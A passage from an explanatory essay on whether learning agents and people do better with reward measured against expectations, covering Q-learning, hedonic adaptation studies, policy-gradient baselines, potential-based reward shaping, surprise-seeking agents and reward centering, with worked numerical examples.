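# Does reward relative to expectations help or hurt learning agents?

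## Reward, expectation and hedonic adaptation

Relative reward is reward minus a reference point, such as an average, a learned expectation or a level that someone aspires to. An agent (a person, an animal or a program) can learn from relative reward or from absolute reward, which has nothing subtracted. People compare what they get with what they expected, so a 3% pay rise pleases someone who expected nothing and annoys someone who expected 10%. Designers of learning programs can supply either kind of reward, and their choice affects what a program learns and how fast.

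Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward, or borrows its vocabulary. Niv (2009), reviewing its use in research on animal conditioning, notes that its models all use a single number to direct learning. If everything an agent learns depends on one number, how that number is computed matters a good deal.

### How a reinforcement learner works

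At each step the agent is in some state (a position in a maze, say), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward from the present step onward. In an episodic task, which has a final step, the return can be a plain sum. In a continuing task, which has none, that sum may grow without limit, so the agent shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

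$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, point out that the designer and the agent often have different objectives in this kind of work. The designer's objective is the largest plain sum of rewards over the agent's whole life, while the agent, which has no information about how long it will live, maximizes the discounted sum. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now.

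The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state under a given policy. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) illustrates this with an example that has two states, which can be pictured as rooms. In the first room, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or cross to the second room for a reward of −1. Staying in the second room gives a reward of 2 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying there forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so crossing is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The agent should therefore cross, but it first has to learn that crossing is better.

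Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does this by keeping a table of Q-values and correcting one entry after each step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error $\delta$ by which the agent corrects its estimate. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and every estimate starts at 0. The agent crosses and receives −1, so $\delta$ = −1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = −1, and the Q-value of crossing drops to −0.1. After one try, the right action looks worse than the wrong one. Next the agent stays in the second room and receives 2. The error is 2, and the estimate for staying rises to 0.2. The next stay gives the same reward, but now $\delta$ = 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.9, and the estimate rises to 0.39. After 45 stays the estimate has reached 3.6 and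 the error has shrunk to about 0.2, although the reward is still 2.

When this agent returns to the first room, its Q-values are still −0.1 for crossing and 0 for staying. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would never cross again. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks at random among all actions with probability $\epsilon$. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it crosses by chance about once in twenty steps. The error is now −1 + 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.1 = 0.9, and two such crossings are enough to raise the Q-value of crossing above that of staying. Exploration usually sacrifices some reward, since most random actions are worse than the best known one.

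### The reward prediction error

The quantity $\delta$ is the reward prediction error, or temporal difference error. It combines the difference between actual and expected reward with any change in what the agent expects to follow. Daswani and Leike call these two parts "payout" and "good news", and illustrate them with an airline passenger who gets a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the total is well below zero. They also prove that an agent with correct value estimates has an expected prediction error of zero, so the positive and negative errors caused by chance cancel on average.

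Dopamine neurons appear to signal something like this error. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded these neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. Daswani and Leike, citing Niv's review, write that dopamine has a strong connection to the temporal difference error in parts of the mammalian brain.

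An animal with such neurons, or a Q-learner, can still value rewards it has learned to predict. In the two-room example, the error shrinks towards zero as the Q-value rises towards 4, but the agent chooses by Q-value. It uses the comparison with expectation to correct its estimates, so it still prefers the second room just as strongly once nothing there surprises it.

### Hedonic adaptation

Human feelings may fade in a similar way. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or pain of a lasting change as expectations catch up with it, and since an essay of 1971 by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell it has gone by the nickname "hedonic treadmill". Daswani and Leike read it as prediction error at work: after a marriage or an injury people learn to predict their new lives correctly, and the average error returns to zero. (They concede that this does not explain why some people are steadily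 happier than others.)

The most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of mundane events. Retellings have exaggerated the result. For example, the psychologist Dan Gilbert told a lecture audience that lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy a year after the event. Ten years later, he acknowledged that he had misstated the study, as Collins recounts in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*

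Even without the embellishment, a sample of 22 winners is weak evidence. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, rescaled the 1978 result to an effect on happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per \$100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval from about −0.035 to 0.063. The average prize was about \$1.2 million, so if the effect is proportional to the prize (a strong assumption, as they warn), the upper end would be a gain of about three quarters of a standard deviation for a typical winner. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one. The 1978 controls also came from telephone books rather than from among the lottery's players, and the study compared the groups at only one moment, so it could not have detected happiness fading over time.

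The Swedish study by Lindqvist and colleagues is much stronger. They surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize. They had also registered their analysis in advance. Each \$100,000 in prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect showed no sign of fading; among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058. For happiness the estimate was 0.016, which they could not distinguish from zero. The happiness result broadly agrees with the 1978 study, but the lasting rise in life satisfaction contradicts the conclusion people drew from that study, that winners adapt completely. Nobody in the survey had won within the previous five years, so it could have missed an early rise in happiness that later faded. A prize also makes its winner richer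 both in absolute terms and relative to the neighbours, so the study cannot separate those two causes.

Surveys that follow the same people for years show that adaptation depends on the event. Richard Lucas used large German and British panels that recorded life satisfaction before and after major events. He found that most people return to their earlier level within a couple of years of marrying, but insisted that "adaptation is not inevitable", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Recovery after the death of a spouse takes about seven years and may be incomplete, according to a summary of the panel research in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) found little evidence in German data that men adapt to unemployment.

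The answer also depends on whether the survey measures people's feelings or their judgements of their lives. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) pooled 313 samples with 65,911 people and eight kinds of family and work event. For most of these events, they found stronger and more consistent effects on judgements than on feelings. This is at most a suggestive parallel to the two-room agent, with feelings as the fading error and judgements as the lasting Q-value. But the Swedish estimate for happiness, though small, does not shrink with time either.

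### Satiation

Adaptation is easy to confuse with satiation, but they have different causes. The fourth slice of pizza gives less pleasure than the first because the eater is no longer hungry. Expectation has little to do with this, since the fourth slice is less enjoyable even to someone who foresaw every bite, and a surprise pizza is no treat to someone who has just eaten. The fourth month in a bigger house may also give less pleasure than the first, but there the house and the need for space are the same and only the resident's expectations have changed. A day without food restores the pizza's appeal, whereas another month in the same house doesn't bring back the pleasure of the first week.

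Designers can build satiation into a reinforcement learning agent without a reference point, by making hunger part of the state and letting the reward depend on the state. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built simulated agents this way. Eating removes an agent's hunger for one step, and the hunger then returns. If a designer mistook satiation for adaptation and subtracted the agent's expectation from its reward, a hungry agent would get no reward from a meal it had correctly predicted.

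### Objective and subjective reward

Singh and colleagues had a more general question in mind: what reward should a designer give to a learner? They separate two things that textbooks usually merge. The objective reward is the one that the task sets and by which the designer judges success (they write of evolution, and so of "fitness"). The subjective reward is the one from which the agent actually learns. Given an agent $A$, a set $R_A$ of candidate reward functions and a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, the optimal reward is

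$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\,[F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the history of the agent's life in environment $E$ while it learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the objective score of that life. In other words, the designer tries out subjective rewards and keeps whichever one yields the most objective reward.

In the main example from Singh and colleagues, the best reward function penalized thirst, although the objective reward did not. The agent lives for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and scored each at the best learning rate and exploration rate on a coarse grid, so that none would do badly just because of poor settings. The best function gave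 −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent thus received 0.04 less per step if it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward had some such penalty, but the useful range was narrow. When the reward for relieving thirst was too large, agents drank when they could have been eating.

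The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is short. Q-learning can in principle learn from food alone that trips to the water are worthwhile, but this takes many steps, and the penalty builds that knowledge in from birth. In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best subjective reward favoured opening boxes from the start, when doing so did not increase fitness, so that agents were ready to get the food when it appeared.

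"Optimal" here means the best of the 3,240 candidates for one kind of agent in one family of environments. With a different lifetime or learning method, another candidate could be best. None of the candidates compared reward with an expectation, so the experiment does not support relative reward. It does provide a fair way to test such rewards, and Dubey and colleagues later used it on rewards built from expectations and aspirations.

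Whether relative reward helps or hurts therefore depends on what the reward is relative to, which could be the agent's average reward, its own Q-value, or a target from a designer or a neighbour. It depends just as much on where in the agent the subtraction happens. The Q-learner in the two rooms subtracts its prediction inside the learning update, and its estimate still climbs to the full 4. If a designer subtracts the prediction from the reward before the update, the agent estimates a different quantity and may change its preferences. The answer also depends on the standard of success, which could be the objective reward over a whole life (including early mistakes), the quality of the policy at the end of learning, or the agent's own subjective reward, which may be very low even when the agent serves its designer well.

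## Subtracting the expectation in the learning update or in the reward itself

Nearly every reinforcement learner compares reward with an expectation at some point. The Q-learner in the two rooms does so at every step, but it still pursues absolute reward. If an action gives a reward of $r$ and nothing follows, a learning rate of 0.1 changes the estimate $Q$ to $Q + 0.1(r - Q)$, which equals $0.9Q + 0.1r$. This is a running average of absolute rewards, and the subtraction is just a convenient way to compute it. If the designer subtracts the expectation from the reward before this step, the agent averages the differences instead.

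### Baselines in the learning update

Some agents adjust their policy directly instead of choosing by Q-value. Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the present state, where $\theta$ is a number (or a few billion numbers) that the agent can adjust, and let $R(a)$ be the reward that follows. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient (the direction in which $\theta$ should move to raise it) is

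$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

The agent can't compute this average without trying every action. In the policy gradient method, it instead takes one action, multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction.

A baseline is a quantity $b$ that the agent subtracts from the reward inside this update. If $b$ does not depend on which action the agent took, then

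$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting $b$ therefore doesn't change the expected gradient, whether $b$ is a good prediction of the reward or a number picked at random. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof in one line for baselines that vary from state to state.

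A good baseline does reduce noise, however. Suppose two actions give rewards of 101 and 100, and the agent takes the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two are equally likely, and $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the agent's estimate of the gradient is 50.5 if it tries the first action and −50 if it tries the second. The mean is the correct 0.25, but the standard deviation is about 50. With a baseline of 100.5, the two estimates are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the mean is still 0.25 but the standard deviation is 0.

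The difference matters as soon as the agent acts on its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, one try moves $\theta$ to 5.05 or −5, depending on which action the agent tried. The agent then takes the better action with a probability of 99.4% or 0.7%. With the baseline, that probability rises to 50.6% whichever action it tried.

The spread doesn't usually vanish completely. Once the agent takes the first action 90% of the time, its expected reward is 100.9, and using that as the baseline cuts the standard deviation from about 30 to 0.24. A baseline of 100.1 would remove the spread entirely. This is closer to the reward of the rarer action, for which $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is larger. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the best baseline in general, which depends on the policy as well as on the rewards. The expected reward is easier to learn, and according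 to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) it gives almost the lowest possible variance.

In tasks with many steps, the usual baseline is the value of the state, $V(s)$. The advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state. An agent that learns $V$ alongside its policy can use the reward prediction error $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ as a noisy estimate of the advantage. Trainers of language models often use the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline instead. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) analyses this choice. In all these methods, an action that yields a reward of 100 can count as a failure because another action in the same state yields more. If learning goes well, the agent still ends up with the policy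 that earns the most absolute reward.

A baseline can also affect how well learning goes. An agent that now takes the better action 0.7% of the time may need a long time to recover from one unlucky try. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) points out that researchers had hardly studied how baselines affect optimisation apart from reducing noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) then examined the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities. Its variance is unbounded with or without a baseline, but the agent provably converges to the best policy when the baseline is the state value. This baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the probability of the best action from shrinking to zero.

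All of this works only if the agent subtracts the same amount for every action in a state. If the agent with two actions instead subtracted its correct prediction for whichever action it took, it would get 101 − 101 = 0 for one action and 100 − 100 = 0 for the other, and could no longer learn which was better.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Changing the reward itself is riskier, even when the change looks helpful. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, and rewarded it for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because doing so earned it reward.

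Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple example in which an agent moves along a row of positions to a goal worth 100. Each step earns −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does better by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then earns −2, as it did before the bonus was added.

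The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a life that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the discounted additions come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

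Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (as long as the potentials are bounded). Every policy's return from $s_0$ therefore falls by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant or shifting them all equally.

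A good potential can speed up learning a great deal. In one of their experiments the agent had to cross a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and the potential was a rough estimate of the number of steps left. This works because the estimate is close to the true value of each state, and the true value is an especially good potential. In the two-room example from earlier, the values under the best policy are 1 and 4. With these as potentials, crossing earns −1 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 0, while staying in the first room earns 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. The agent no longer has to discover the second room's riches before it can see that crossing is better. Shaping of this kind is relative reward, since what the agent receives is its prediction error against perfect predictions, and here it helps. (Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the designer could get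 the same learning updates by putting the potential into the starting Q-values.)

A designer who knew the true values would have no need to train the agent, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current estimate, multiplied by a weight $\eta$, as the potential. This potential changes during training, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. The paper proves that the learning rule still converges if $\eta$ is between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The shaping multiplies the value of each state by $1/(1+\eta)$, but it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the agent still ranks them in the same order.

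Adamczyk and colleagues also tried the method on 40 Atari video games. Performance improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they picked the best of six weights separately for each game, with only five runs per weight, and some of the winners may have been lucky. The theorem doesn't explain the gains, because with their discount factor of 0.99 it covers positive weights only up to about 0.005, and the smallest positive weight they tried was 0.5. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that ordinary potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster on a humanoid robot, though it was less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards.

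### Adding up prediction errors

With the agent's value estimate $\hat V$ as the potential, the shaped reward is $r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, which is the reward prediction error $\delta$. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers an agent that pursues the discounted sum of these errors, and calls the expected sum the expected prediction error. The same cancellation as before gives

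$$U^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\Big] = V^\pi(s_0) - \hat V(s_0)$$

In words, the prediction errors add up to the true value of the policy minus the agent's estimate at the start.

This works even if the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose the agent in the first room estimates the rooms' values as 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 4. If it crosses, its first error is −1 + 0.5 × 1 − 3 = −3.5, and each later step in the second room gives an error of 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5. The discounted sum is −3.5 + 1.5 = −2, which is the true value of crossing, 1, minus the estimate, 3. If it stays in the first room forever, every error is −1.5 and the discounted sum is −3, which is 0 minus 3. Crossing is better by 1, the same margin as for an agent that pursues absolute reward.

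As long as the estimate is frozen, pursuing surprise is the same as pursuing value. Many policy-gradient programs already sum errors this way using generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies each later error by an additional factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum is the return minus a baseline. The program uses that sum to update its policy, and the baseline cancels on average.

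The equivalence breaks down if the estimate changes while the agent is collecting its errors. Write $\hat V_t$ for the estimate that the agent holds at step $t$. The potentials no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = G_0 - \hat V_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\big(\hat V_t(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The last term is negative whenever the agent raises its estimate of a state it is about to leave, so an agent that pursues surprise loses reward when it learns that a state is good. Daswani and Leike, who define an agent's happiness as its prediction error, write that an agent maximizing its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner". Gershman's equation shows that this claim is too strong when the agent's estimates are frozen, but the claim is right when they keep up with experience.

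Surprise needs a careful definition in agents that store their estimates in a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) examine two interpretations of the temporal difference error that can give different values in these agents. A designer who makes the error the agent's goal would have to choose one.

### Three agents and two arms

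A simple example is a choice between two levers, or "arms", one of which always gives a reward of 10 and the other 6. Each pull is independent of the others, so there are no future rewards to discount.

An ordinary learner ends up with Q-values of 10 and 6. If the designer subtracts the agent's Q-value for the chosen arm from the reward before the ordinary update, the update subtracts it a second time, so the error is $r - 2Q$. The error reaches zero when $Q = r/2$, so the Q-values settle at 5 and 3. The agent still prefers the better arm, but the gap between the Q-values is half as large.

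A third agent learns a prediction for each arm from the absolute reward. It also learns action values from the surprise (reward minus prediction) and uses them to choose. The predictions go to 10 and 6, the surprises go to 0, and eventually so do both action values. The agent then has no preference between the arms, and if it picks at random, it earns 8 per pull on average, while the other two agents can earn 10.

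| What the agent learns from | Arm paying 10 | Arm paying 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Reward minus half the higher Q-value | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Reward minus the chosen arm's Q-value | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward minus a separately learned prediction for that arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the method of Adamczyk and colleagues with $\eta = 0.5$. It subtracts the same amount from both arms, so the gap between them stays the same.

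The second agent kept its preference only because choosing an arm does not affect later rewards. In the two-room example, subtracting the chosen action's Q-value from the reward changes the decision. The Q-value of staying in the second room settles at 1.33, where $Q = 2 + 0.5Q - Q$. The Q-value of crossing settles at −0.17, where $Q = -1 + 0.5 \times 1.33 - Q$, and staying in the first room is worth 0. The agent therefore stays in the first room forever and misses the reward of 2 per step in the second. In general, doubling these Q-values gives exactly the Q-values of an ordinary learner with half the discount factor, so the subtraction makes the agent more short-sighted. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding back the discounted potential of the next state.

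The third agent is indifferent between the arms only because it has a separate prediction for each. If it had one prediction for the whole situation and always pulled the better arm, that prediction would be 10. Switching to the worse arm would bring a surprise of −4, so the agent would have a reason not to switch. But suppose it switched anyway and kept pulling the worse arm, with a learning rate of 0.1 for its prediction. The surprises would be −4, −3.6, −3.24 and so on, adding up to −40 as the prediction fell to 6. Hedonic adaptation is very harmful here because the agent's disappointment would fade while it continued to get 4 less than it could on every pull.

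### Surprise as a way to choose goals

Gershman uses the indifference in a model of agents that set their own goals, as people do when they enter window-cleaning contests or try to visit a record number of pubs. The agent picks a goal state, gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere, and works out how to reach it. If it picked goals by value, it would choose the nearest achievable one again and again. At the end of a maze, it would stay put and choose the same goal again, or retrace its path if it could.

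If the agent picks goals by expected prediction error instead, it stops choosing goals it has mastered. Suppose it can earn 0.9 from a familiar goal and expects 0.9. From a second goal it could earn 0.5 but expects only 0.2, and from a third, far beyond its abilities, it earns and expects nothing. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0.3 and 0, so it picks the second. Once its estimate for that goal matches what it can earn, it moves on. While it pursues any one goal, $\hat V$ is the same for every route, so with a frozen estimate it still takes the best one. Subtracting the expectation therefore distorts only the choice between goals, as Gershman intends.

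He also considers a mixture, with weight $w$ on value and $1-w$ on expected prediction error, which works out as $V - (1-w)\hat V$. With $w = 0.1$ and the two arms, the scores start at 10 and 6. After the agent has learned all about the better arm they are 1 and 6, so it tries the other one. After it has learned about both, they are 1 and 0.6, and it returns to the better arm for good. The mixture thus gives an agent that explores and then settles down. (Gershman argues that it is also hard to game by self-deception.)

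This is difficult because an agent knows only its estimate of a goal's value, not the true value. If it could predict its own prediction errors perfectly, it could correct the estimate at once and would have no errors left to pursue. So it needs a second learner to anticipate where the first is too pessimistic, and the second must keep adjusting as the first one's estimates change. Gershman acknowledges that the agent must anticipate its errors but does not work out an algorithm for this.

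He does offer psychological evidence, but its quality is uneven. The best of it shows that adults and four-year-olds prefer tasks at which they are improving, which tend to be neither too easy nor too hard. As evidence of hedonic adaptation, he cites the small 1978 lottery study and the finding that people tire of a food they eat repeatedly, though the second looks more like satiation. He also cites a gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. But Daswani and Leike fitted their own prediction-error model to data from 17,658 people who played a smartphone version. Its average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model based on reward alone. They call the analysis inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two models made similar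 predictions.

A different weakness of Gershman's explanation of curiosity is that it can accommodate both seeking and avoiding information unless expectations are measured. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid the genetic test, and he suggests that they are too optimistic and so would expect a bad surprise. Pigeons, by contrast, sought information in a 1974 experiment. They preferred an option that rewarded them half the time to one that always did, provided that a coloured light told them the outcome in advance. Gershman supposes that the pigeons are too pessimistic. Surveys show that people at risk of Huntington's underestimate their risk, but nobody has measured what the pigeons expected.

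*Subjective functions* is a theoretical proposal with no experiments, and Gershman says the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". The closest thing to a test is *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Parker and Sheppard steered agents towards actions with positive prediction errors. The agents learned faster in bandits, grid worlds and simple control tasks, and reached better final policies in some of the harder environments. This supports using positive surprise to guide exploration, but the study did not test whether agents can also use it to choose their goals.

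Pursuing surprise of either sign is less attractive, because an agent may seek out disappointments or get stuck wherever outcomes are random. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) nevertheless made it work in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* by training one policy to pursue the objective reward and another to pursue the absolute value of the first policy's prediction errors. The agent mixes the two policies while it gathers experience.

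They had to solve two problems that any designer of a surprise-seeking agent is likely to meet. The first is that absolute errors are never negative, so an agent rewarded for their sum has an incentive to avoid finishing its task. They therefore had the second policy seek the single largest error instead. The second problem is that the errors shrink as the first policy learns, which can destabilise the second policy. They gave the second policy's value estimator a summary of the first one's current estimates so that it could account for the changes in its reward. One of the resulting agents performed well without retuning across tasks with frequent rewards, rare rewards, and rewards that discourage exploration. Its surprise-seeking policy affected only which experiences it collected, while its other policy still learned from absolute reward.

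## Using the average reward as the reference point

An agent's average reward is a safer reference point than a separate prediction for each action, because the agent subtracts the same number whichever action it takes. In a task that never ends, this subtraction does not change the ranking of policies and can greatly speed up learning, but it can make the wrong policy look best if the task does end.

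### A constant and a remainder

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, worked on continuing tasks and proposed that the agent subtract its average reward from every reward it receives. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that a policy earns in the long run. Subtracting $\bar r$ at every step lowers the discounted sum by $\bar r + \gamma \bar r + \gamma^2 \bar r + \dots = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, so the value of a state splits into two parts:

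$$V(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde V(s), \qquad \tilde V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (r_t - \bar r)\Big]$$

The first part of a state's discounted value, the average reward divided by one minus the discount factor, is the same in every state, so it can't help the agent choose. It also grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With an average reward of 5, it is 500 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5,000 at 0.999. The second part, the centred value, distinguishes good states from bad ones and barely changes as the discount factor approaches 1, a result that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962.

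In the two-room example, the best policy eventually earns 2 per step. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the rooms are worth 1 and 4, the constant is 4, and the centred values are −3 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rooms are worth 197 and 200, but the centred values are still −3 and 0. Without centring, an agent whose estimates start at 0 has to raise each one by about 200. An error of 2% in one estimate is then enough to hide the difference of 3 between the rooms.

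Centering is a case of potential-based shaping. If every state has the potential $\Phi = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ equals $-\bar r$, so the best policy stays the same by the theorem of Ng and colleagues. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that an agent that knew its average reward in advance could get the same updates by starting all its Q-values at $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ instead of centering.

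Centering preserves all of the agent's preferences, including the bad ones. Crossing to the second room is worth $-1 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive only if $\gamma$ is above 1/3, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.3$ stays in the first room forever, with or without centering. A higher discount factor corrects this short-sightedness, and centering makes a high discount factor practical.

Average-reward learning drops the discount factor. The agent instead maximizes the average reward per step, and the value of a state is the undiscounted sum of the differences $r_t - \bar r$ from that state onward. Without the subtraction, this sum would usually be infinite. If a discounted agent's discount factor is close enough to 1, its best policy also has the highest average reward.

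### Estimating the average

An agent rarely knows its average reward, so it needs an estimate $\bar R$. The simplest is a moving average:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(r - \bar R)$$

where $\beta$ is a small learning rate. The agent then uses $r - \bar R$ in place of $r$ when it updates its values.

A moving average of the reward works well as the reference point if the agent learns about the policy it is following. But many agents learn off-policy, estimating the values of one policy while following another. Q-learning, for example, estimates the values of the best policy while the agent takes some actions at random. The moving average measures what the agent actually earns, which may be quite different from what the policy it is learning about would earn.

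Suppose an agent pulls the two levers that pay 10 and 6 at random while it learns the values of the best policy, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The best policy earns 10 per pull, but the moving average of the rewards settles at 8. Subtracting 8 instead of 10 from each reward adds 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 to the Q-values, which settle at 200 and 196.

Naik and colleagues therefore prefer to update the estimate with the reward prediction error:

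$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. Once the Q-values are accurate, pulling the worse lever produces no error, because the agent expected the lower reward. A pull of that lever therefore no longer drags the estimate down. With $\eta = 1$, their formula puts the final estimate at 9.93 and the Q-values at about 7 and 3, however often the agent pulls each lever (as long as it keeps trying both).

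The estimate doesn't quite reach 10, so a little of the constant remains. Naik and colleagues find that the value it settles on is generally hard to interpret. The estimate tends to be closer to the true average when there are many states and actions.

The two methods were compared on a row of seven states, where stepping off the right end gave a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gave 1, and both returned the agent to the middle. The agent had to evaluate a policy that goes left or right with equal probability, which averages a reward of 0.25 per step, but it went right 70% of the time while learning. The moving average climbed to about 0.5 because the agent spent more time near the right end. Reweighting the agent's actions to match the other policy does not fix this, because the agent still visits the states near the right end too often. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate of 0.5 shifts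 every value by −25, which is as far from zero as the +25 shift without centering. The estimate based on prediction errors stayed much closer to 0.25.

A wrong estimate of the average reward mostly slows learning. Ordinary Q-learning is the same as centering with a fixed estimate of 0, and with a table of Q-values it still converges to the right answer.

### Experiments in continuing tasks

In the main experiment in *Reward Centering*, jobs with one of four priorities arrive in a queue, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Accepting a job earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to its priority, but occupies a server for a while. Rejecting it earns nothing. Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning 50 times for each setting, with 80,000 steps per run. For a fair comparison, they used the ordinary learner's best learning rate at each discount factor.

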